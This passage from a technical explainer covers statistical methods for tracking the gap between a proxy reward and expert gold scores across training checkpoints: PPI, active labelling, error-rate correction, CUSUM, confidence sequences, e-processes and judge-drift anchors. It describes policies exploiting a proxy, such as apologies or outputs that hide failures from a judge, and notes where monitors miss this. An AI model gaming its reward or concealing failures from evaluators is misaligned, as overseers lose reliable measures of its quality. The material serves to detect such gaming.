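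An exploit can also spread without reaching the top band. Suppose an apology raises the calibrated score of a failed answer from 0.40 to 0.65. On a hard prompt where every other answer scores 0.40, training favours the apology, even though 0.65 is far below the table's average of 0.94 for the top 1%. Experts who read only the highest-scoring outputs would miss it. Labels from the lower bands can reveal it, and so can best-of-n, which would select the apology because it scores higher than the other answers to the same prompt.

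## Combining a few expert labels with many proxy scores

In the example, experts label 200 of the 50,000 outputs at each checkpoint, so the other 49,800 have only a proxy score. Averaging the calibrated proxy over all 50,000 gives a very precise estimate with an unknown bias, while averaging the gold labels gives an unbiased estimate with a margin of error of ±0.035. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two into an estimate that is unbiased even if the proxy is poor. If the proxy is good, the estimate is also more precise than one from the labels alone, but the gain is usually modest and may shrink as training goes on.

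### The estimate and its variance

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023. The developers average the calibrated proxy f(S) over every output. Then they take the gold score minus the calibrated proxy for each labelled output, and add the average of these differences:

estimated quality = mean of f(S) over all outputs + mean of Y − f(S) over the labelled outputs.

The second term is the proxy–gold gap with its sign reversed. At checkpoint 10, the calibrated proxy averages 0.76 and the correction should be near −0.10, so the estimate is about 0.66. The developers get estimates of both quality and the gap from the same 200 labels.

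The variance, as Chen and colleagues give it, is

σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n,

where N is the number of outputs with only a proxy score, n is the number of labels, σ_f is the standard deviation of f(S), and σ_e is the standard deviation of the error Y − f(S). With N near 50,000 the first part is negligible. In the second part, σ_e is 0.20, while the gold scores themselves have a standard deviation of 0.25. The margin of error therefore falls from ±0.035 to ±0.028, as if the experts had labelled about 312 outputs. At checkpoint 6, where the true gap is 0.03, a typical interval for the gap now runs from 0.002 to 0.058. It just excludes zero, though it still includes the limit of 0.05.

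The proxy scores improve the estimate by correcting for chance differences between the labelled sample and the whole pool. If the 200 labelled outputs happen to be better than average, their proxy scores will probably be above average too, and the developers can detect this by comparing those scores with the pool's average.

A bad proxy makes the estimate worse than the labels alone. The error variance is

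σ_e² = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2Cov(Y, f),

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the gold scores. If f(S) had no correlation with Y but kept its standard deviation of 0.15, σ_e² would be 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.085, and the developers would need 36% more labels than if they had ignored the proxy.

A tuned version, PPI++, limits this harm by giving the proxy a weight λ (a new quantity, not the mixing share in importance sampling):

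estimated quality = mean of Y over the labelled outputs + λ × (mean of f(S) over all outputs − mean of f(S) over the labelled outputs).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives the plain average of the labels. The bracket averages zero over repeated random samples, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. For a large pool, the variance is

(σ_Y² + λ²σ_f² − 2λCov(Y, f))/n.

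The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to λ is zero, at λ = Cov(Y, f)/σ_f². This is the slope of the line that best predicts gold scores from the calibrated proxy. At the start of training, the mapping f makes this slope 1. Suppose the correlation later halves to 0.3 and the two standard deviations stay the same. The best λ is then 0.5. If λ stayed at 1, the estimate would have the same variance as one from the labels alone, and if the correlation fell below 0.3, its variance would be higher. In practice, the developers estimate λ from the labels.

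### How many labels the proxy saves

Substituting the best λ into the variance gives σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the gold score and the automatic score. The number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ². Chen and colleagues recommend this as a rule of thumb for planning. The table applies it to the example, in which detecting a change of 0.05 between two checkpoints took 393 labels at each.

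| Correlation with gold scores | Labels needed at each checkpoint | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 393 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 358 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 252 | 312 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 1,050 |

Proxy scores save few labels unless they correlate strongly with those labels. The best of Lyu and Thompson's calibrated judges, which explained 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, would reduce the number of labels needed from 393 to about 360.

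Using the same automatic score in a cleverer way won't help much. No asymptotically unbiased estimate can have a lower variance than one that uses the average gold score at each value of the automatic score, which the mapping f provides if it is still accurate. Scoring more outputs helps only up to a point. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the gains levelled off once the unlabelled pool was 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled sample. This matters if automatic scores cost money, because with 200 labels, a pool of 2,000 to 4,000 scored outputs is nearly as good as one of 50,000.

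The same paper includes tests on medical data. For a study of blood pressure, models using age or a few body measurements explained 22% to 26% of the variance and reduced the number of labels needed from 187 to between 142 and 149. For a study of pancreatic cells, the best predictor explained 98% of the variance, but the number of labels needed fell only from 785 to 306 because the unlabelled pool had just 500 cells.

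When the developers give both checkpoints the same prompts, the number of labels saved depends on how well differences between the checkpoints' proxy scores track differences between their gold scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows this for pairs of translation systems. Suppose half the variance in gold scores comes from how hard the prompt is, and the proxy measures prompt difficulty perfectly and nothing else. Its correlation with gold scores is 0.71, which looks excellent. But the paired comparison already removes the effect of prompt difficulty, so the proxy saves no labels. The developers should calculate the correlation between the differences in proxy and gold scores before they count on a saving.

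### Whether training lowers the correlation

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the scores bunch together, which is one reason to expect the proxy to become less useful. If the standard deviation of f(S) fell from 0.15 to 0.10 and that of the error, σ_e, stayed at 0.20, the squared correlation would drop from 0.36 to 0.20. PPI would still need the same number of labels, because that number depends on σ_e. Plain labelling would need fewer, because the gold scores would also vary less, so PPI's advantage would shrink.

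Exploits do more damage. If a tenth of the outputs use a trick that makes the calibrated proxy 0.5 too high, the error variance rises from 0.04 to 0.0625. With λ at 1, the developers then need 56% more labels for the same precision, even though the average gap is only 0.05. In some groups of outputs, such as the top bands at checkpoint 6, the correlation between score and quality is negative. PPI++ can still use the proxy there, since λ can be negative and the saving depends on ρ². With λ fixed at 1 and a correlation of −0.3, the developers would need 72% more labels than without the proxy.

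There is little direct evidence that the correlation between a proxy and expert scores falls during training. The lower agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found after reinforcement learning was not clear evidence of drift, and they measured accuracy on pairs rather than correlation across outputs. Nobody appears to have published the correlation at successive checkpoints of one run. The expected fall is an inference from how optimisation works, so the developers should estimate the correlation again at every checkpoint. If the true correlation is 0.6, an estimate from 200 labels will usually be between about 0.5 and 0.7.

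### A separate judge

PPI can use an automatic score other than the proxy. The developers could score the same outputs with a language model that isn't part of the reward, and use those scores in PPI to estimate average quality. Subtracting that estimate from the average calibrated proxy score gives the gap. Training doesn't directly select for outputs that this judge overrates, so its correlation with gold scores should decline less during training than the proxy's.

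A separate judge helps more when it doesn't share the proxy's mistakes. If both overrate long, confident answers, the judge will overrate a policy that learned to write them during training. The expert labels correct this bias in the estimate, but more of them are needed to reach the same precision. The judge's advantage also shrinks if developers use it to choose which checkpoints to keep or which training settings to try next, because this also optimises for the judge's scores, though more weakly than training on them would.

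They can also use both scores, with a linear regression that predicts gold scores from the proxy and the judge together. The number of gold labels needed for the same precision then falls by the share of variance that the two scores jointly explain. A few hundred labels are enough to fit two or three such predictors, but not dozens.

### The factor-two limit

It is easier for a judge to evaluate policies weaker than itself than policies that match or exceed it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) bounds how many expert labels a judge can save on policies at least as strong as the judge. Its main result applies when experts and the judge both grade outputs pass or fail. Let b be the share of outputs that experts pass, and a the share on which the judge and the experts agree. If a is at least one half and no greater than b, then ρ² is at most one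 half. In that case, 200 expert labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate at best as precise as 400 expert labels alone, however many outputs the judge scores.

They also prove that, with random samples of these pass-or-fail verdicts, no unbiased method has lower variance than PPI++. The proof covers methods that treat the verdicts as a black box and do not model how they depend on the prompt.

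Dorner and colleagues treat b as a measure of the policy's ability and a as a measure of the judge's, which is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. The condition also compares the judge with one that passes every output. Such a judge would agree with the experts on a share b of outputs, so the limit applies to any judge that agrees with them no more often than that. If experts already pass 98% of a policy's outputs, the limit will apply to most judges, because few will agree with the experts more than 98% of the time.

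Suppose experts pass 90% of outputs and the judge agrees with them on 90%. In the best case, the judge rejects all of the bad outputs, which are 10% of the total, and also rejects good outputs that make up another 10%. Half of its rejections are wrong, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' (ρ²) is 0.44. Combined with many judge scores, 200 expert labels then give the same precision as 360 expert labels alone. If the judge instead misses half of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects as many good ones as it misses bad ones, ρ² is 0.20, and the 200 labels are equivalent to about 250.

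The limit loosens if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the policy. With half as many mistakes, PPI can cut the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues have a weaker result for a judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts. They recalibrate the probabilities, then measure the average probability that the judge gives to the experts' verdict. If this average is no greater than b, PPI again gains at most a factor of two, but they do not prove that every other unbiased method has the same limit. Both results assume that experts give pass-or-fail labels, so neither strictly covers the running example, where gold scores lie on a scale from 0 to 1. In that example, the proxy's correlation with the gold scores would need to be above 0.71 to save more than half the labels.

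In the experiments, the gains were mostly smaller than the theoretical limit. One experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gains were larger, slightly exceeding two for Llama 3 70B but staying below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. On MT-Bench, where experts choose between chatbot answers, the gain from using GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. These models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the policy, so better judges do not remove it if policies improve just as fast.

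A judge that usually agrees with experts can still be biased. If experts pass 80% of outputs and the judge agrees with them on 90%, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 70%, if all its mistakes are wrongful fails, to 90%, if all are wrongful passes. The mistakes could go in opposite directions for two policies, so a judge with 90% agreement on each is certain to rank them correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If experts fail 5% of outputs and the judge fails a random 5%, they agree on 90.5% of outputs, even though the judge's verdicts give no information about the experts' verdicts.

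Dorner and colleagues give a case in which the bias reverses a ranking. Several yes-or-no classifiers are correct wherever the judge is correct, and also on some cases the judge gets wrong. The judge counts each of those extra correct answers as an error, so the best classifier ranks last. In real data, the ranking of the top ten models on MMLU was badly scrambled when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key. During training, the same effect could make a policy that has become better than its judge appear to be getting worse.

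### Strata and a choice of labels

Using one λ for the whole checkpoint can waste information. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give an example in which predictions rise with the true value in the upper half of the data and fall with it in the lower half. The overall covariance is zero, so PPI++ sets λ to zero and gets no benefit from the predictions. Using the predictions only in the upper half reduces the variance by up to 16%. A similar problem arises when a proxy's scores track quality except near the top. The developers can handle it by estimating quality separately in each score band, with a different λ and correction for each.

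Adding strata leaves fewer labels in each one for estimating its λ and its correction. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the formulas were least reliable below about 25 labels. With 20 labels and a very accurate predictor of pass-or-fail outcomes, the planned power was about 10% too high, and strongly skewed scores made the small-sample errors worse. A total of 200 labels is therefore enough for five strata of 40 but not for ten strata of 20.

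Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, gives each output its own chance of being labelled. It divides the correction for each labelled output by that chance, as in importance sampling. An output with typical prediction error e and selection chance π contributes about e²/π to the variance. For a fixed expected number of labels, the total of these contributions is smallest when π is proportional to e. This is Neyman's rule again, with the error of the automatic score in place of the spread of the gold scores.

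In practice the developers have to predict e, and a wrong prediction can increase the variance more than a right one reduces it. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.10 for half of the outputs and 0.26 for the other half, which is roughly 0.20 overall, as in the example. Labelling the two halves in the ideal proportions reduces the variance by 17%, while swapping those proportions increases it by 68%.

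This may help explain a result from Sfyraki and Wang's *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026). They reran Zrnic and Candès's code on a post-election survey, changing only how far predicted uncertainty influenced the choice of labels. Ignoring uncertainty gave slightly narrower intervals than the original equal mixture of uncertainty and chance. On two more real datasets and a synthetic one, labelling at a constant rate did about as well as the mixture and often better. They first suspected unreliable uncertainty estimates, but think these may not be the whole explanation. Their analysis shows that if a rule sets the chance of labelling before looking at the item, a standard learning algorithm settles on the highest rate the budget allows. A rule that looks at the item may still bring gains, but given these results, the developers should compare an active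 scheme with plain random labelling on old data before they adopt it. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) offers diagnostics for when such schemes gain or lose efficiency.

Most of these methods use a weighted coin flip to decide whether to label each output, so the number of labels varies. A plan for 200 labels would often produce 185 or 215. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, replace the coin flips with a method that keeps each output's chance of selection the same but always picks exactly the planned number. In large samples its variance is never higher, and the advantage is greatest when the predictions are biased, as they are in a drifting run. If the proxy overstates quality by 0.10 and chance adds a tenth more labels than planned, the correction is about a tenth too large. At checkpoint 10, letting the number of labels vary would make the variance 25%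 higher than keeping it fixed. Skalnes and Oberst also found that simple random sampling can beat both methods when the predictions are very bad.

Any scheme has to keep labelling some examples at random. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, studied platforms that choose which models people compare next. They prove that these platforms must make some of their choices at random if the judge is imperfect, although a better judge reduced the amount needed.

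### Rare failures

Automatic scores help least in estimating the rate of a rare failure from a random sample. In one medical dataset used by Chen and colleagues, 1.8% of the 33,126 skin images showed melanoma. The best of three classifiers ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time. Even so, using its scores reduced the planned number of labels only from 1,334 to 1,296, because its predictions explained less than 5% of the variance.

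A judge might flag 90% of failures and 5% of good outputs. If 20% of outputs fail, ρ² is 0.67 and using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by two thirds. If 1% fail, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, ρ² is 0.13, and the reduction is about an eighth.

The same judge is much more useful for deciding what to label. At a failure rate of 1%, it flags about 6% of outputs, and 15% of those are failures, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. If the developers treat the flagged outputs as a stratum and divide the labels by Neyman's rule, the variance falls by 73% rather than 13%. Active labelling helps here because the judge's flags strongly indicate where the uncertainty lies, which was not the case in the survey data. As with any stratified plan, the danger is that a new kind of failure will appear in the more sparsely labelled stratum, here the outputs that the judge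 does not flag.

### Correcting a judge by its error rates

There is an older way to correct pass-or-fail verdicts. Let θ be the true failure rate, h the share of failures that the judge flags, and q the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The overall share of flagged outputs is θh + (1 − θ)q. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which comes from epidemiology:

θ = (share flagged − q)/(h − q).

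In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same relation to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit into the share of outputs the judge would flag at that failure rate, then allow a margin for uncertainty in h and q. The test detects a safe model less often than versions of PPI do, but its users learn what kind of mistakes the judge makes. All the practical methods they tried did worse than a test with h and q known exactly. Labels are scarcest for h. If 5% of outputs fail, 200 labels include about ten failures, and an estimate of h from those ten has a standard error of around 13 percentage points.

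*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts h and q to plausible ranges taken from the labels and estimates everything together. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The average squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods that did not use strata. When the method also divided outputs into strata by the judge's confidence, the error was up to 30% lower than with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. The method is attractive for tracking a run, but less so for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit, where the bias could matter.

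### Why each checkpoint needs its own correction

The judge's error rates can change during training, so estimates made at the start may give the wrong failure rate later. Suppose that h is 0.8 and q is 0.1 at the start, and that the judge flags 17% of outputs at a later checkpoint. With the original error rates, the formula gives a failure rate of 10%. But if training has taught the policy to hide its failures, so that the judge now catches only half of them, and q is unchanged, the failure rate is 17.5%. Both cases produce the same share of flags, so we can't tell them apart from the flags alone.

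Reusing a PPI correction has the same fault. Applying the checkpoint 6 correction of −0.03 to the average calibrated proxy at checkpoint 10 gives an estimated quality of 0.73, but the true quality is 0.66. The policy would appear to have improved by 0.06 since checkpoint 6, although it has become slightly worse. Reusing an old correction assumes that the gap has not changed, which is what the check is meant to test.

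Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much harm this can do across different models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one judge, h − q was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, using the true answers in place of human labels.

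| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction made the raw error worse, and its 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, on the wrong side. Dividing by h − q magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, especially when the judge is poor. Using separate error rates avoided false confidence only because the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but estimated the lead at about three times its true size. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly equal and the judges were better, PPI++ came close to the truth, while the shared correction still showed a confident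 lead for Qwen.

Successive checkpoints of one policy are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so reusing a correction between checkpoints should usually cause less error. But training pushes the policy towards outputs that the proxy overrates, and if the judge overrates similar outputs, its errors may grow in the same direction at each step. Fiedler suggests comparing h − q between models before sharing a correction. Making that comparison between checkpoints requires new labels, which developers could use to compute a new correction instead.

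The developers can still use older labels to choose λ, to improve the predictor that goes into PPI, or to decide which outputs to label next. An outdated choice makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that the correction comes from the current policy's outputs. The mapping f should stay fixed wherever it defines the gap, so that a change in the gap reflects a change in the policy and not in the scale. If the developers compute a new correction at every checkpoint, they test for drift many times in one run. Statisticians have extended PPI to e-values, which are used to build e-processes, to handle this kind of repeated testing.

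## Testing for drift from checkpoint to checkpoint

If the developers run a test at the 5% level on each of ten independent samples and nothing is wrong, the chance of no false alarm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. The risk is roughly the same for a training run with one test at each of ten checkpoints.

Pooling the labels only reduces the chance of a false alarm. If the developers test the growing pool after each of ten equal batches, the tests overlap and the chance falls to about 19%. But it keeps rising with further tests, and with enough of them a false alarm becomes certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated sequences of up to 1,000 coin flips and computed a lower confidence bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that error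 rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it as the flips came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the planned looks. With ten looks, each test runs at the 0.5% level, and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81. Detecting a change of 0.05 between two checkpoints with 80% power then takes about 666 labels at each checkpoint, up from 393. The developers have to either fix the number of looks in advance or spread the 5% over an endless series of increasingly strict tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two such series, and both gave looser bounds at every sample size than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

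### CUSUM

The oldest of these methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Let d be the calibrated proxy minus the gold score on one output, so that the average of d is the proxy–gold gap. After each label, the developers update a running total:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + dₙ − k).

They raise an alarm when the total, C, exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k is usually halfway between a gap they can tolerate and one they want to catch. The total tends to fall while the gap is below k and rise while it is above k. Because the total can't go below zero, a long stretch of small gaps early in the run does not hide later drift.

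CUSUM's guarantee concerns the average number of labels before a false alarm, called the average run length. To choose h, the developers normally assume that the labels are independent and that they know the distribution of d before the drift. In the ten-checkpoint example, the tolerated gap is 0.05, the gap to catch is 0.10, and d has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the errors are normal, k = 0.075 and h = 3.14 give an average of 2,000 labels between false alarms when the gap stays at exactly 0.05. With the same settings, a gap of 0.10 triggers the alarm after about 103 labels on average.

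The whole run has only 2,000 labels. With an average of 2,000 labels before a false alarm, around 60% of such runs would have one if the gap stayed at 0.05 throughout. Reducing that to 5% means raising h to about 5.5, which lengthens the average delay to nearly 200 labels.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, and there is a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of the intervals contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at one sample size fixed in advance. For normal errors with a known standard deviation σ, one version after n labels is

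mean of d ± (1/n)√[(nσ² + c) ln((nσ² + c)/(cα²))],

where α is the allowed chance of error and c is a positive constant chosen before the data arrive. The choice of c determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. With σ = 0.20, α = 0.05 and c = 0.9, the margin after 200 labels is ±0.043, compared with ±0.028 for an ordinary interval. In return, the developers can look after every label and raise the alarm as soon as the lower end passes 0.05.

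Other confidence sequences need only bounded scores and assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas used two kinds to monitor classifiers. One is based on betting and assumes that the mean stays constant, while the other allows the mean to change and bounds the average of all the means so far. Because the error rate before deployment is itself an estimate, they put an upper bound on it. They raised an alarm only when the lower bound on the current rate exceeded that upper bound by more than a set tolerance. In one test, they gave corrupted images of digits to a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits, which people can still read easily, was the only corruption that consistently did serious harm.

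### An e-process for the gap

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues used an e-process to audit systems for failure modes, and the same kind of bet works for the proxy–gold gap. The developers now bet that the gap is over the limit. The stake starts at 1, and each new label multiplies it by

1 + λ(d − 0.05),

where λ is the size of the bet, which they must set before seeing the label. As in the audit, the alarm comes when the stake reaches 20.

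If the true gap is 0.05 or less, each factor averages at most 1, so the stake does not grow on average, whatever the betting strategy. Suppose the developers stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, and let p be the chance that this ever happens. The average stake when they stop is at least 20p and at most 1, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often they check. The e-process does not assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that when there is no drift to report, the expected gap on the next output, given everything seen so far, is at most 0.05.

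The argument requires that the stake never become negative, which limits λ. Gold scores and calibrated proxy scores run from 0 to 1, so d can be as low as −1. The factor is then 1 − 1.05λ, which is negative if λ exceeds 1/1.05, or about 0.95. At that limit, a single label with d = −1 would permanently reduce the stake to zero, so a slightly smaller λ is safer.

The number of labels needed depends on how fast the logarithm of the stake grows. For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. With a true gap of 0.10, d − 0.05 has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so its mean square is 0.0425. If λ is 0.9, the average growth per label is about

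0.9 × 0.05 − 0.9² × 0.0425/2 = 0.0278.

The stake has to grow by ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 108 labels.

We can check the approximation against an exact case. Suppose d is either 0.30 or −0.10 with equal probability, which gives the right mean and standard deviation. Each label then multiplies the stake by 1.225 or 0.865. The logarithms of these factors average 0.0290, so the stake reaches 20 after about 103 labels. For normal errors the exact growth is 0.0284, which gives 105 labels, or about 109 because the last label usually takes the stake past 20. An estimate of 110 is therefore close enough for planning.

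The number of labels needed to raise an alarm varies a lot from run to run. About half of the alarms would come within 92 labels, 80% within 150 and 91% within 200. An ordinary one-sided test at a single planned sample size needs 99 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap, so being able to check at any time requires about 50% more labels.

The table shows average delays for other gaps and other limits on false alarms, with λ fixed at 0.9 and normal errors.

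| True gap | Alarm at 20 (5% limit) | Alarm at 100 (1% limit) | Alarm at 200 (0.5% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 300 labels | 450 labels | 515 labels |
| 0.10 | 110 labels | 165 labels | 190 labels |
| 0.15 | 43 labels | 66 labels | 75 labels |

The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the alarm threshold, so lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more labels. The size of the gap affects the delay much more. A gap of 0.08 is over the limit, but the 200 labels from a single checkpoint would usually be too few to detect it.

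The size of the bet, λ, also has to suit the size of the gap. With λ at 0.2, a gap of 0.10 takes about 330 labels. With λ at 0.9 and a gap of 0.06, the stake tends to shrink because the bets are too large for such a small excess over 0.05. A common rule sets λ to the average past value of d − 0.05 divided by the average of its square, within the permitted range, and bets nothing if the average of d − 0.05 is negative.

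### Using automatic scores between labels

The e-process above learns only from labelled outputs. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extended it to outputs that nobody labels. Let e be the factor that an output would contribute if an expert labelled it, ê the factor predicted from automatic scores, and π the chance that the output gets a label. An unlabelled output multiplies the stake by ê, and a labelled one multiplies it by

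[e − (1 − π)ê]/π.

If we weight these two cases by their probabilities, the ê terms cancel and leave e. The guarantee therefore holds even if the predictions are bad, and the developers can retrain the predictor whenever new labels arrive.

The factor for labelled outputs must not be negative either, so π has to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest possible values of e. Bets must therefore be small when labels are rare. In the example, experts label one output in 250 and d could be anywhere between −1 and 1, so λ can be at most about 0.002. Even with perfect predictions, the stake would then take about 30,000 outputs, including 120 labelled ones, to reach 20 at a gap of 0.10, which is no improvement on the ordinary e-process. The developers can do better by using the proxy score they already have for each output, because once f(S) is known, d can vary only between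 f(S) − 1 and f(S). This roughly doubles the largest safe bet and halves the number of labels needed with perfect predictions.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that identifies types of forest cover, with labels for about 0.5% of the stream. They checked whether the model's error rate had risen more than a set tolerance above the rate measured before deployment, again with an alarm at 20. They compared the prediction-powered e-process with one that used only the labels and with a third method that filled in the missing labels with predictions without correcting them. None of the methods raised an alarm on an unchanged stream. When the researchers gradually corrupted the labels, the prediction-powered e-process detected the problem much sooner than the one that used only labels. The third method was the fastest, but it raised its alarm before the error rate had passed the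 limit. In a further experiment, the prediction-powered method detected an abrupt change that the labels-only method missed.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined automatic scores with a confidence sequence instead. At each step they had one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. They estimated the error rate with the tuned form of prediction-powered inference, choosing its weight using only earlier steps. They then compared a lower bound on the running average of the error rate with an upper bound on the error rate before deployment.

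| Task | Limit crossed at step | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with automatic scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with increasing noise | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

Automatic scores shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A method without any labels failed to raise an alarm on the images. On the question-answering task, a better predictor led to an earlier alarm, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. When the weight on the predictions was fixed at 1 instead of adapting, the small model's average was step 528, about the same as with labels alone.

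These gains are modest partly because adding predictions widens the range of the estimate. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, but with a weight of 1 the corrected estimate can lie anywhere from −1 to 2, and the confidence sequence has to allow for that. Zhang and colleagues show that predictions speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider range. Most of their experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so detection would take longer with a 5% limit. The labels came from existing datasets, and the results don't measure the noise in expert judgement.

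### Has the judge changed?

Many companies monitor a deployed product by having a strong language model judge a sample of its outputs. If the scores fall, the product may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human ratings. The current judge rescores these outputs at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchor set, so if the judge's scores on it shift relative to the human ratings, the judge must have changed.

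Li ran two tests side by side. The main test used a cheap judge on every output and a strong judge on 30% of them, with a separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion. The second test used an e-process to track the difference between the strong judge's scores and the human ratings on 200 anchors, scoring one anchor for every five new outputs.

A judge that becomes stricter can trigger both tests, and the main one may react first. Li therefore added a guard window, which lasts for a set number of outputs after the main test raises an alarm. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test or during this window, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test has not done so by the time the window closes, the verdict is that the product changed.

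The experiments used human-rated answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries of Reddit posts. Li ran 60 streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchor test reported a changed judge in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of 60 summary streams. A second comparison in the paper gives 97% for HelpSteer2, probably because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change. The median delay was about 500 outputs, or roughly 100 anchor scores. With only 50 anchors, and one scored for every 20 outputs, the test caught the change 7% of the time.

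The procedure never attributed the new judge's scores to the product, but this was an easy test of the guard window because the main test looked only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge could not trigger it. Li created a harder case by telling the original judge to score more strictly. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the procedure wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. A window of 300 reduced this to 10. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further and the anchor test reacted sooner, the errors fell from 5 to none. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the product. Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A team that gets this verdict therefore still has to check the product.

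Li compared the anchor e-process with two alternatives on the same anchor scores. The first, a rolling z-test, compares a recent average with the starting value at the 5% level after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of drift-free summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the e-process. The second, Page–Hinkley, is a relative of CUSUM. After tuning on 60 drift-free streams, it kept false alarms to 8% or less, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of summary streams.

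Anchors are useful in training wherever a model acts as grader or judge, since an unnoticed update to the model would change the scale of its scores. But an anchor test cannot detect a policy that has learned to exploit an unchanged judge, because the judge would score the old anchors as before while overrating the policy's new outputs. Li's main test would also miss this, because it treats the strong judge as correct and looks for falling scores, whereas scores rise during training.

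To adapt the method, the developers would replace the strong judge in the main test with experts who label new outputs at each checkpoint, and would test whether the proxy–gold gap grows. They would use the anchors to check the experts, who would rescore a few old outputs mixed in with the new ones. A shift in those scores would suggest that the experts' standards have changed. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they repeated one comparison in most batches. The developers should also add outputs from later checkpoints to the anchor set, because a judge's or expert's standards may change for a new style of answer but not for an old one.

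### Gradual drift

Most of these experiments involve a single abrupt change, whereas training moves the policy a little at every update. Suppose the gap over the ten checkpoints is 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.045, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The gap passes the limit at checkpoint 8 and ends at twice the limit. But its average over the run is only 0.037, so a monitor that tests the running average should never raise an alarm. Such a monitor suits a deployed product, where the total harm to users may be what matters. In training, developers care more about the current checkpoint.

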